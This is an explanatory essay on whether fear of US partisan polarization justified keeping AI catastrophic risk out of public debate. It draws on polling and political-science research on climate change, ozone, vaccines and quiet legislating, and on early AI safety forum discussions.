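# Fear of partisan polarization as a reason to keep AI risk out of public debate

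## The argument that public attention would make AI risk partisan

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The term does not cover other harms from AI, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. Before 2023, most of the thinking about AI risk came from a fairly small group of researchers, writers and donors known as the AI safety community. Many of them preferred to make their case to experts and officials rather than to the general public. One reason for this informal low-profile norm was the fear that if the public started to care about AI risk, Democrats and Republicans in the United States would take opposite sides on it, as they had on climate change. Public attention came anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the years up to the midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence on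 whether the fear was sound.

Fear of polarization explains only part of the norm of keeping AI risk out of public debate. Some AI safety people expected lay audiences and the press to distort the message, and some did not want to offend the AI researchers whose cooperation they needed. Others worried about premature regulation, or thought that talking about AI's dangers would advertise its power to people who wanted that power.

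### The terms

Salience is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue. Petrol prices are more salient than the technical standards for petrol pumps because drivers see the prices on signs every day. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that shows supporters which side of an issue is theirs. For example, a voter who has never thought about a proposed bypass might oppose it after hearing that her party's mayor does.

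Partisan sorting happens when positions on an issue come to line up with party membership. Suppose a town is evenly split over a dog park, with supporters in both parties. Five years later the town is still evenly split, but nearly all the supporters are Democrats and nearly all the opponents are Republicans. Issue polarization is the resulting distance between the parties, and it can differ between voters and politicians. If 80% of the town's Democrats and 30% of its Republicans want the dog park, the party gap among voters is 50 percentage points, regardless of what the council does.

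Parties can move apart like this without anyone changing their mind. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina imagines 300 voters: 100 Democrats (70 liberals, 30 conservatives), 100 moderate independents, and 100 Republicans (30 liberals, 70 conservatives). If the conservative Democrats and the liberal Republicans swap parties, no one's opinions change, but the gap between the parties in their share of liberals grows from 40 points to 100. If instead the moderates all become liberals or conservatives and join the parties in the existing proportions, the middle disappears but the gap stays at 40. Fiorina reads the American record as showing that voters have mostly switched parties to match their views, as in the first case, while in Congress both changes have happened.

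Sorting also affects how people feel about the other side. In *I Disrespectfully Agree*, Mason (2015) uses national election surveys to argue that as party and ideology lined up, bias towards one's own party, activism and anger all grew more than disagreement about issues did. If the same applies to AI risk, a party's supporters might fight a safeguard they don't dislike because the other party proposed it.

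### The argument, premise by premise

The core of the fear fits in one sentence, and someone wrote roughly that sentence in the discussion under *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. It could happen, the comment runs, that "one party happens to start discussing the issue before the other", after which the other party takes the opposite stance and voters adopt the stance of their party. With the steps before and after that turn it into a reason for keeping quiet, the argument is:

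1. Public attention to AI risk draws in politicians.
2. One party takes up the issue first.
3. The other party takes the opposite side.
4. Each party's supporters follow their leaders.
5. A legislature divided by party then blocks safeguards, or reverses them when control changes hands.
6. Therefore people who want safeguards should persuade experts and officials quietly.

The least disputed step in the argument is that public attention draws in politicians. It would be supported if legislators changed their agendas after the public's concerns changed, and weakened if long public worry led to no bills or speeches. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes a study in which state legislators responded both to constituents and to national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own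 states. So attention tends to reach lawmakers through the most partisan part of the public, which fits the argument. But if national politicians can also set the agenda, quietly persuading a few of them might start the same process.

Counting early bill sponsors, hearings and speeches by party would show whether one party takes up AI risk first. A lopsided count would support that premise, and joint sponsorship would weaken it. AI policy in general began closer to joint sponsorship. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes robust support from both parties for some state AI bills between 2019 and 2022. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that it matters which party comes first. It lists four features of a proposal that can trigger party-line reactions: how it defines the problem, what policy tool it uses, who backs it, and which policy area it falls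 in. A bill on AI in policing, for example, revives more old party disputes than one on AI in disaster planning. If these triggers matter more than timing, advocates could go public and still avoid a partisan split by being careful about what they propose and with whom. Polarization would still be something to fear, but the case for silence would be much weaker.

There is decent evidence that the other party takes the opposite side, at least for one kind of attention. *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) examines Senate voting from 1981 to 2004 and finds the parties systematically further apart on items from the president's agenda, even after controlling for subject matter. The proposed explanation is that a president's success helps members of the president's party and can hurt members of the other, so the opposition has a reason to resist whatever the bill contains. Garlick's *National Policies,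 Agendas, and Polarization in American State Legislatures* finds a similar pattern in 25 states from 2011 to 2014, where the parties differed more in roll-call votes on policies that were also on the congressional agenda. Neither study isolates the effect of public attention. A president's sponsorship publicizes an issue but also signals which party supports it, and an issue can become prominent without that sponsorship. A run of prominent issues on which the parties stayed together would refute the premise. *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy* offers social media as a possible example, with little confidence.

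One commenter in the same discussion gave a different account of why parties take opposite sides. The commenter argued that making AI safe would probably require slowing its development, which would hurt AI companies and people who benefit from their products. Those people would look for political allies. Joining an existing party is much easier than building a new coalition, and once they had joined one, their opponents would move toward the other. On this view, the cost of the policy causes the split, and publicity at most affects when it happens. Expensive proposals should therefore divide the parties even when almost no one has heard of them, whereas if publicity were the cause, even cheap and harmless proposals should divide the parties once they became famous.

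Fiorina summarizes the research as showing that the political class sorts into parties by opinion first and the attentive public does so later. In his example, abortion, convention delegates had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision of 1973, but Democratic and Republican voters took nearly two decades to line up with them. Meanwhile, the average American continued to think abortion should be legal in about four of six circumstances listed in a long-running survey. This sequence is consistent with voters following their leaders, but it could also arise if voters switched to the party that shared their views. Fiorina notes that people generally change their views to suit their party, but he also cites a study which found that on abortion they more often changed party to suit their views. Researchers can distinguish the two by surveying the same people over several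 years or by running experiments that randomly attach a party's name to a proposal. Because sorting can take so long, agreement among voters a year or two after their leaders split would be only weak evidence that voters don't follow them.

The last premise is that a party split can block legislation. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so a united opposition can usually stop them. The writers Simon Bazelon and Matt Yglesias went further with their "Secret Congress" theory, which holds that Congress passes bipartisan bills because few people are watching. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* objects that the causation could easily run the other way, since bills that nobody minds attract little coverage. The infrastructure law of 2021 was prominent throughout and still won votes from both parties in the Senate. The host of the Niskanen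 Center podcast episode *Compromise Still Works in Congress and with Voters* points out that Congress still passes most legislation with wide bipartisan support. This is a problem for the strong form of the premise, although a count of laws gives renaming a post office the same weight as licensing AI developers. The strongest evidence that attention breaks up bipartisan support would be a bill that lost its sponsors from one party after becoming famous for reasons unrelated to its contents, such as an accident.

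Even if all five premises are true, the advice to stay quiet does not quite follow, because it also assumes that AI safety people could control how much attention the subject got and that quiet persuasion could deliver the safeguards they wanted. On the second assumption, *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy* already pointed out that politicians who want to be re-elected attend to what the public cares about, so silence might keep the issue bipartisan but also keep it off the agenda. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that policy areas the public follows may be more prone to party conflict but harder for interest groups or technocrats to capture. In AI policy, the best-funded interest groups are the companies that a law would regulate.

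### Worry, policy and votes

"AI has become partisan" can mean that one party's voters worry more about AI, that the two parties' voters want different policies, or that politicians vote along party lines. Any of these can happen without the others.

Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI by 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey from that June in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Two years earlier, the figures had been 59% and 46%. The question concerned AI in daily life, and someone can dislike chatbots in schools without expecting a catastrophe. The parties differed more on whom they trusted to regulate AI. In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted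 the United States to regulate it effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Much of the gap in trust probably reflects who was in the White House, but it could still lead equally worried people to oppose each other's preferred regulators.

Voters in both parties can favour the same policy by different margins. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* in 2026, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans favoured a formal government review before companies widely release the most advanced models. A news outlet could accurately headline a result like this as division, because of the 12-point gap, or as consensus, because majorities in both parties agree.

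Politicians may not vote the way their voters want. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) reported that majorities of voters in both parties supported five proposals then before Congress to regulate AI. A few weeks earlier, a Republican White House had published a plan opposing such regulation. Legislators can also divide before most voters have a view. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied roll-call votes on state AI bills in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that the team had identified 181 bills and that the data, which ended in 2022, were already dated. Jacobson and colleagues cite the study as evidence of party divides over consumer protection.

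The argument for keeping AI risk out of public debate depends mainly on how politicians vote, because their votes decide whether safeguards pass. A gap in worry between the parties' supporters is relevant only as an early sign of how politicians will vote, or as something politicians later respond to.

### When a split is costly

How much partisan polarization would matter depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If researchers find cheap technical methods that companies adopt because unreliable products sell badly, a deadlocked Congress would do little harm. But safety may instead require governments to license the most powerful systems or halt their development for years. That would take legislation that hurts rich companies and survives several changes of government, and opposition from one whole party could defeat it.

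In a middle case, good methods exist but companies will not use them unless forced to. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, thinks the actual situation is close to this and that political will is scarcer than technical solutions. A partisan split would then be harmful even though the fixes were ordinary.

The commenter who blamed polarization on the cost of slowing AI concluded that it "seems inevitable" unless safety proves really easy or AI advances too fast for politics to react. If so, a party split is hardest to avoid in the situation where it would do the most harm, and keeping AI risk out of public debate could at best delay it.

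### Why the argument is mostly about the United States

*Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy* apologises in passing for its "U.S.-centrism", but its premises depend on something like the American system. When there are only two large parties, one that wants to distinguish itself from its rival has only one other side to take. Countries that elect legislators by proportional representation usually have more parties, and a party there can side with a rival on AI while opposing it on taxes.

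A two-party system is not enough to turn public attention into deadlock, though. Fiorina recalls that political scientists long expected such systems to produce broad, overlapping parties, and American parties did overlap for much of the twentieth century. The argument also depends on the partisan sorting of recent decades and on institutions that let a minority stop a bill. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, a government with a solid majority can usually pass a safeguard over the opposition's objections. This weakens the claim that partisanship would block safeguards, and leaves only the risk that the next government repeals them.

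The American case still matters in other countries because many of the companies building the most advanced systems are American, and Congress has more direct power over them than any foreign parliament does.

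## How climate change and other issues became partisan, or did not

People who fear that publicity will split the parties on AI risk usually point to climate change. It is a useful precedent because pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about it for decades, so we can compare when the parties moved apart with when the possible causes occurred. But the hole in the ozone layer was also front-page news, and Democrats and Republicans dealt with it together.

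### The party gap on climate change

Climate change became a national story in the United States during the hot summer of 1988, and at first it was not a partisan issue. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Environmental laws still passed easily. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, recounts that 89 senators and 401 of 426 voting House members supported the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Jim Inhofe, a Republican, cosponsored the bill in the House. Twenty-five years later, as a senator, he threw a snowball in the chamber to cast doubt on global warming.

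Ordinary Democrats and Republicans still agreed with each other about global warming in 1997. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) collected two decades of answers from Gallup polls, including on whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table adds March 2026 figures from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

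| Year | Democrats saying the effects have begun | Republicans saying so | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Democrats' answers to this question changed more than Republicans' until 2008, although the usual account is that Republicans turned against climate science. The Democratic share rose by 24 points, while the Republican share fell by 6. Republicans' views changed more on whether the news exaggerates global warming. Between 1997 and 2008, the share who thought so rose from 37% to 59% among Republicans and fell from 27% to 17% among Democrats.

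The parties now also disagree about the cause. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was mainly responsible for warming. In 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%. The gap on policy is about as wide. In a March survey of 3,524 adults, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the gap on that question has never been below 51 points in the decade Pew has asked it.

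Politicians split before voters did. The League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. In the 1970s Republicans scored only slightly lower than Democrats, but Guber reports that by 2013 the parties' average scores were more than 70 points apart. Conservatives were already fighting the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, when their voters were still four points from Democratic voters. Fiorina described the same order of events for abortion.

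Some of the partisan gap on climate change reflects a wider divide over the environment. In a 2017 Gallup poll, Democrats were 48 points more likely than Republicans to worry a great deal about global warming, but they were also 35 points more likely to worry about air pollution and 31 points more likely to worry about extinct species. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that voters have sorted by party across whole areas of policy rather than issue by issue. If they are right, climate change would have divided voters to some extent even if the press had ignored it, because they were already divided over environmental regulation in general.

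### Four explanations for the split

Researchers have blamed the split on cues from party leaders, organized opposition from industry, dislike of the proposed remedies, and the party identity of the people who gave the warnings. These explanations overlap a good deal, but they have different implications for whether less publicity would have helped.

The evidence for party cues is fairly strong. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 into a running measure of climate scepticism, then compared it with a software analysis of news coverage from the same years. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with the messages of party leaders that appeared in the news, especially those of Democrats. Merkley and Stecula conclude that many Republicans were reacting against the other party's leaders. The correlation could be misleading,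 since Democrats might have spoken up more when scepticism was already rising, so the researchers also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans, and the results pointed the same way.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely than other conservatives to doubt climate change, but equally likely to doubt evolution, which politicians seldom discuss. Party cues would explain this difference, whereas a general distrust of scientists would not.

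One study came close to measuring the effect of publicity directly. In the autumn of 1997, President Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty, and news coverage of global warming surged. *American Opinion on Global Warming* (Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook, 1998) compares interviews with 688 adults just before the campaign with a second national survey after it. Overall opinion barely changed, and most Americans still believed that global warming was real, harmful and worth fighting. But the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart. This looks like what people who want to keep AI risk quiet are afraid of, but because the publicity came from a Democratic White House, the surveys can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of learning which side the president was on.

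The messenger explanation is closely related to the one about party cues. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre in California, argues that Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they already opposed. The obvious example is Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. If a Democratic messenger were enough to repel Republicans, the film should have made them less worried, but in the Gallup figures that Dunlap and colleagues collected, the share of Republicans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 19% in 2006 to 24% in 2007. A change of five points among a few hundred people could be noise, and over the next year more Republicans came to think that the news exaggerated the problem, but Republican concern did not collapse after the film.

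Republican concern about climate change fell sharply after Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008. From 2008 to 2010, the share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun fell from 42% to 29%, and the share who worried a great deal fell from 21% to 11%. Democrats also became somewhat less worried, probably because of the recession, but the decline was much smaller. Al Gore's film apparently did less to reduce Republican concern than a Democratic president's support for a climate bill.

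Dunlap and colleagues put more weight on organized opposition. They describe a "denial countermovement" of fossil fuel companies, business associations, conservative think tanks and media, and a few dissenting scientists. They argue that conservatives attacked the science mainly because they feared it would lead to regulation. In 2009, donors connected to the countermovement funded groups that steered protests by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against Obama's policies, towards opposing his climate bill.

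Merkley and Stecula's analysis of the news can't rule out industry opposition as the main cause of the partisan divide on climate change. Donors can change what a party's politicians say by funding their campaigns or their rivals', and voters will then hear what the politicians say as an ordinary party cue. If industry opposition was the main cause, keeping climate change out of public debate would not have helped much, because an oil company's lobbyists will read a carbon tax bill even if no newspaper covers it.

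Dislike of the remedies can also make people doubt the problem. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In their experiment, 22% of Republicans who read about climate policies based on government regulation accepted a scientific forecast of rising temperatures, compared with 55% of those who read about free-market policies. The type of policy had little effect on whether Democrats accepted the forecast.

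But this cannot explain the timing on its own. Republicans had known for years that the main remedies involved regulation, and in 2001 most of them still accepted that humans were causing the warming. Democrats disliked expensive remedies too. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or spare developing countries from limits. A remedy's party associations could also change quickly. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, campaigned for a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits. The next year Obama backed a cap-and-trade bill, and only eight House Republicans voted for it. The recession may have changed some minds, but Obama's support for the bill surely changed some too.

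Publicity alone is not the cause in any of the four explanations. Industry would oppose an expensive bill even without publicity, and people who dislike regulation would dislike it too. The explanations based on party cues and messengers do require publicity, because voters can't react to a leader they never hear. But both imply that publicity would do little harm if leaders of both parties gave the same message or if the best-known messengers belonged to neither party.

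Advocates cannot fully control when politicians start sending the public cues about an issue. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) uses text analysis of congressional floor speeches from 1996 to 2015 to track how often each party talked about climate change. The congressional agenda shifted with news stories and outside events, so a hurricane or a leaked set of emails can prompt politicians to start sending cues.

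Climate change also got plenty of publicity in other countries, but the partisan split there was smaller or came later. Guber cites a 2015 Pew survey of 40 countries that found people on the left more likely than people on the right to see climate change as a major threat in Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain, as well as in the United States. But between 2006 and 2010, while the subject was constantly in the British press, a Labour government passed ambitious climate laws with the support of the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. These laws set up a system of emissions targets. The agreement between the parties later weakened, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act of 2008.

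### What experiments show about information and party cues

Experiments can separate the effects of publicity from the other influences in real political fights. Dan Kahan and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), which is probably the best evidence that information alone can divide people. Most of the more than 1,800 Americans in the experiment had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre.

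The researchers sorted these people by cultural values, not by party. "Hierarchical individualists" respect traditional authority and dislike interference in markets, while "egalitarian communitarians" care more about equality and collective responsibility. These groups roughly correspond to the American right and left. Some participants received almost no information about nanotechnology before answering questions. The others first read two short paragraphs, one on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks.

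The researchers estimated that about 61% of both groups expected the benefits to outweigh the risks if they had not read the paragraphs. Reading the two balanced paragraphs opened a 63-point gap, with estimates of 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians.

This result is worse news for public advocacy than the history of climate change, because the participants heard from no party leader, lobbyist or celebrity, and nobody proposed a remedy. They apparently used their existing attitudes towards industry and risk to decide which paragraph to believe. If AI risk works the same way, even a neutral explanation of it could divide the public.

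The experiment has limits as evidence. Participants read the paragraphs once and answered immediately, without discussing them with anyone or seeing how events unfolded. The two groups also hold opposite values on the researchers' scale, and many Americans fall somewhere in between. Nanotechnology never became a partisan issue outside the laboratory, but it never became widely known either, so we don't know whether it would have become partisan if it had.

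In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus studied what happens after the parties have taken sides. They ran experiments on oil and gas drilling and on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Apart from a control group, each participant read one argument for the policy and one against, each of which could be strong or weak.

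The researchers combined each pairing with one of three descriptions of the parties. One group of participants learned nothing about where the parties stood. A second learned which side each party favoured, but also that the division was mild, with members of both parties on both sides. A third learned that the parties were starkly divided. The first two groups tended to favour whichever side had the stronger argument. The third group followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

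A slight party lean may therefore do little harm to persuasion, while a stark split between the parties does a lot. Good arguments work best on the public before such a split, so an advocate could read the experiment as a reason to speak early and often rather than stay silent.

### Two vaccines and the ozone layer

Kahan's comparison of two vaccines in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013) is the closest thing to a real-world test of keeping an issue low-profile. Both vaccines protect against viruses that can spread through sex, and American states had to decide whether to require each one for schoolchildren.

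In 1991, federal advisers recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants. States then added it to their requirements for schools and day care, with little public argument. Most parents first heard about it from a paediatrician, and more than 90% of young children eventually received it.

In 2006 regulators approved a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, initially only for girls and young women. Its manufacturer, Merck, quickly began lobbying state legislatures to make it compulsory, and by 2007 legislators in about two dozen states had introduced bills to do so. In Texas the Republican governor, Rick Perry, tried to require it by executive order, but the legislature overruled him. Only Virginia and the District of Columbia adopted requirements in that first wave. By 2012 only about a third of teenage girls had received all three doses.

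Kahan thinks Merck could have avoided this by being more patient. Health departments could then have added the HPV vaccine to their lists, as they had the hepatitis B vaccine, and parents would have heard about it from doctors instead of from politicians on television. An earlier experiment by Kahan and colleagues, *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), gives this view some support. Balanced arguments about the vaccine divided participants by their cultural values. The division grew when each argument came from an expert who seemed to hold the values participants expected, and shrank when the experts swapped sides. During the public fight over the vaccine, Americans repeatedly saw experts on the sides they expected.

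The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differed in ways that weaken it. The HPV vaccine was new, expensive and meant for girls of 11 or 12, which made it hard for parents not to think about sex, whereas the hepatitis B vaccine went to babies of both sexes. The HPV vaccine would probably have met some opposition even if Merck had kept quiet. When Rhode Island's health department required it in 2015 without a new law, parents protested but the requirement survived, which suggests that the administrative route helps even after a subject has become controversial.

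Making policy without public debate also requires someone with the authority to act. Health departments could require a vaccine under laws that legislatures had passed long before. Before 2023 no American agency had a comparable power to require safeguards from the developers of advanced AI, so advocates of such safeguards would eventually have had to ask a legislature for a new law.

Quiet adoption did not protect the hepatitis B vaccine for good either. In December 2025 the federal vaccine advisory committee voted to stop recommending a birth dose for every newborn. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, had replaced the committee's members a few months earlier. The low profile had protected the recommendation for more than three decades, which is a very good result. But few voters had a reason to form an opinion about it, which may have made it easier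 to drop.

Ozone depletion, by contrast, received enormous publicity but hardly divided the parties. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Ronald Reagan's Republican administration helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs, and the Senate approved it 83–0 in 1988. The bipartisan Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 put stricter limits into American law.

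Publicity seems to have helped. In 1987 newspapers reported that Reagan's interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favored hats and sunglasses over a treaty to protect the ozone layer. The resulting ridicule made his position harder to defend than it would have been without public attention.

The parties fought over climate change but not over ozone, and public understanding of the science can't explain the difference. Guber cites a survey from 2000 in which 54% of Americans believed that a hole in the atmosphere caused the greenhouse effect, so many voters could not tell the two problems apart.

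The other explanations for the climate split fit the case of CFCs better. Replacing CFCs was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and stood to make money from substitutes. A conservative president supported the treaty, which gave Republicans a cue to accept it. The warnings also came mostly from scientists rather than from politicians of one party. Some Republicans later opposed the policy anyway. In 1995 Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House, tried to repeal the ban on CFCs, but companies had already switched to substitutes and he failed.

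The ozone case shows that publicity does not always divide the parties, but publicity might still divide them when the remedy is expensive and the industry has no substitute to sell. Whether AI risk resembles ozone or climate change depends largely on how much the safeguards would cost AI companies.

### The case for legislating quietly

Political scientist Frances Lee's *Dividers, not uniters*, a study of roll-call votes, provides the best academic argument for keeping a bill out of the spotlight. A White House speech can bring a bill attention and votes from the president's party, but the study suggests that it also divides the Senate, in which case the bill's supporters may be better off without it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI may have been a divisive signal of this kind.

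Bazelon and Yglesias turned a similar idea into general advice in their 2021 essay on "Secret Congress". They argue that most members of Congress would like to pass some laws and will compromise with the other party when the political risk is low. The risk is high on a famous issue, because activists and primary voters punish members who help the other party, and party leaders don't want to give it a victory it can advertise. On an obscure issue, no one pays attention to who compromises. An advocate who believes this should look for a dull bill, sponsors from both parties and a place in a thousand-page spending package.

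Even climate policy has sometimes passed quietly with bipartisan support. In December 2020 Congress voted to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons by 85% over 15 years. These chemicals replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and they are powerful greenhouse gases. The measure had sponsors from both parties, and President Trump signed it as part of a large spending bill. Few Americans noticed. Two years later 21 Republican senators joined the Democrats in approving an international agreement on the same chemicals. The result might have been worse if a determined advocate had made hydrofluorocarbons as famous as carbon dioxide.

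The limits on hydrofluorocarbons also illustrate the objection that the laws that pass quietly are the ones no powerful group opposes. Large American chemical companies wanted the limits because they had developed the replacements, and environmental groups wanted them too, so there was no fight to keep out of public view. The coal and oil industries would have fought a carbon tax in committee even if it had received little publicity.

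*The Making of Partisan Issues* (Jochim 2012), a dissertation that follows 18 issues through votes in Congress from 1975 to 2004, found a pattern that supports this objection. Jochim argues that when the public is paying attention, members worry more about ordinary voters, and a party that voters distrust on an issue has a reason to compromise. When the public isn't paying attention, members have more freedom to fight, but they usually do so only if organized groups are competing over the issue. So an obscure issue can divide the parties if organized interests disagree about it, but otherwise it stays bipartisan.

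One of her examples is education. In the mid-1990s Republicans fought Clinton over federal involvement in schools and lost public support as a result. In 2001 large majorities of both parties passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which greatly expanded that involvement. Education was still a prominent issue, and Republicans had learned that voters cared about it and disliked their position.

The early environmental laws fit the same account. In 1970, the year of the first Earth Day, the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act unanimously, and only one House member voted against them. Guber describes research from the 1970s that attributed this unity to a surge of public concern that temporarily overrode the usual differences between the parties. The researchers correctly expected those differences to return once the public's attention moved elsewhere.

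Lee's and Jochim's findings are compatible because they measure different kinds of prominence. Lee finds that Congress divides over issues that a president has adopted, while Jochim finds that it unites over issues that the public cares about. Opposing something that voters in both parties want is politically dangerous, but opposing a president's issue can be good politics, at least if the opposing party's voters don't mind. An issue can attract both kinds of attention, as climate change did in 2009, and then much depends on whether voters in both parties still want action.

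A good test of the Secret Congress thesis would be a quiet law that hurt a powerful industry. The ban on surprise medical bills, which passed in the same December 2020 package as the limits on hydrofluorocarbons, comes fairly close. Patients were getting large bills from out-of-network doctors, often after emergencies. Companies that employed those doctors spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements against the proposed ban, and it stalled in 2019. The final law, which both parties supported, let doctors and insurers take their disputes to arbitration, which suited the doctors better than the fixed rates in some earlier versions. Quiet bargaining did restrict an industry that had fought the ban, but the industry delayed the law by a year and won better terms.

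## What AI safety writers said about partisanship, 2012 to 2022

Before 2023, written statements of the worry that AI risk would become a partisan issue were scattered and mostly informal, appearing in posts and comments on two web forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and in two academic papers. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to think that reducing AI risk was one of the best ways. Other AI safety writers of the time also distrusted publicity, but for reasons unrelated to partisanship.

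### The "mind-killer" and the quarrel of 2012

When LessWrong readers began to argue about the politics of AI, they already had a slogan about politics. It was the title of a 2007 essay, *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they have picked a side, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it, even if they weigh evidence fairly in their professional lives. He attributed this to evolution, because people who lost a political argument in a small ancestral band might have been killed, but he offered no evidence for this explanation.

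Yudkowsky's advice in the essay is narrower than its title suggests. He advised people making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics and use, say, Louis XVI instead. He added that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical. His example of what to avoid came from a standard problem in AI: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so is Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky asked whether this example was chosen to make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. So he was already worried about partisan signals in AI in 2007, but only in the classroom. The essay gives no advice on whether to tell the public about AI risk.

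LessWrong readers applied the slogan much more widely. The site reposted the essay in April 2011, and by January 2012 someone had written a rebuttal titled *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*. One commenter found it strange that people who discussed ethics and taking over the world expected never to reach a politically controversial subject. The commenter pointed out that a superhuman AI working as intended would probably reduce every politician's income and status, left or right.

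In April 2012 a LessWrong user asked whether AI risk was becoming a "mind-killer". The user had noticed that some of the site's rudest recent conversations were about whether AI risk was a serious problem and what to do about it. The latest example was the discussion of an exchange between Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a non-profit devoted to AI risk, and Pei Wang, an AI researcher who disagreed with him. Threads about mainstream opinion on AI risk also seemed to go badly when that opinion differed from the usual view on LessWrong. The user worried that people's estimates of the risk were becoming a way to show which tribe they belonged to.

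The tribes in this quarrel were LessWrong regulars and mainstream AI researchers, not political parties. The user was worried about how a few hundred people reasoned, not how voters would behave. The thread is therefore an early sign of concern about tribalism, but not about partisan politics.

One commenter anticipated a later argument for going public, writing that AI risk "can't not become political" if people are ever to take it seriously, so perhaps the bad temper was something to celebrate. Another user answered that because existential risks have the highest stakes, people should be especially careful to reason well about them. The first commenter replied that politicization was an unavoidable stage and much better than total unconcern.

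### Open Philanthropy's reasons for caution

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had more practical worries about publicity. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organization would make AI risk a major priority that year. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that, within 20 years, AI would transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. But he also warned that people trying to do good in this field could easily do harm.

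Karnofsky thought that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk could lead the media to describe it inaccurately, which he believed had already happened to some degree. Inaccurate coverage could then lead governments to regulate too early or in the wrong way. AI researchers who opposed such regulation might become hostile to any discussion of the risks. Their hostility would have been especially damaging to his plans, because he wanted top AI researchers to help lead the work on safety.

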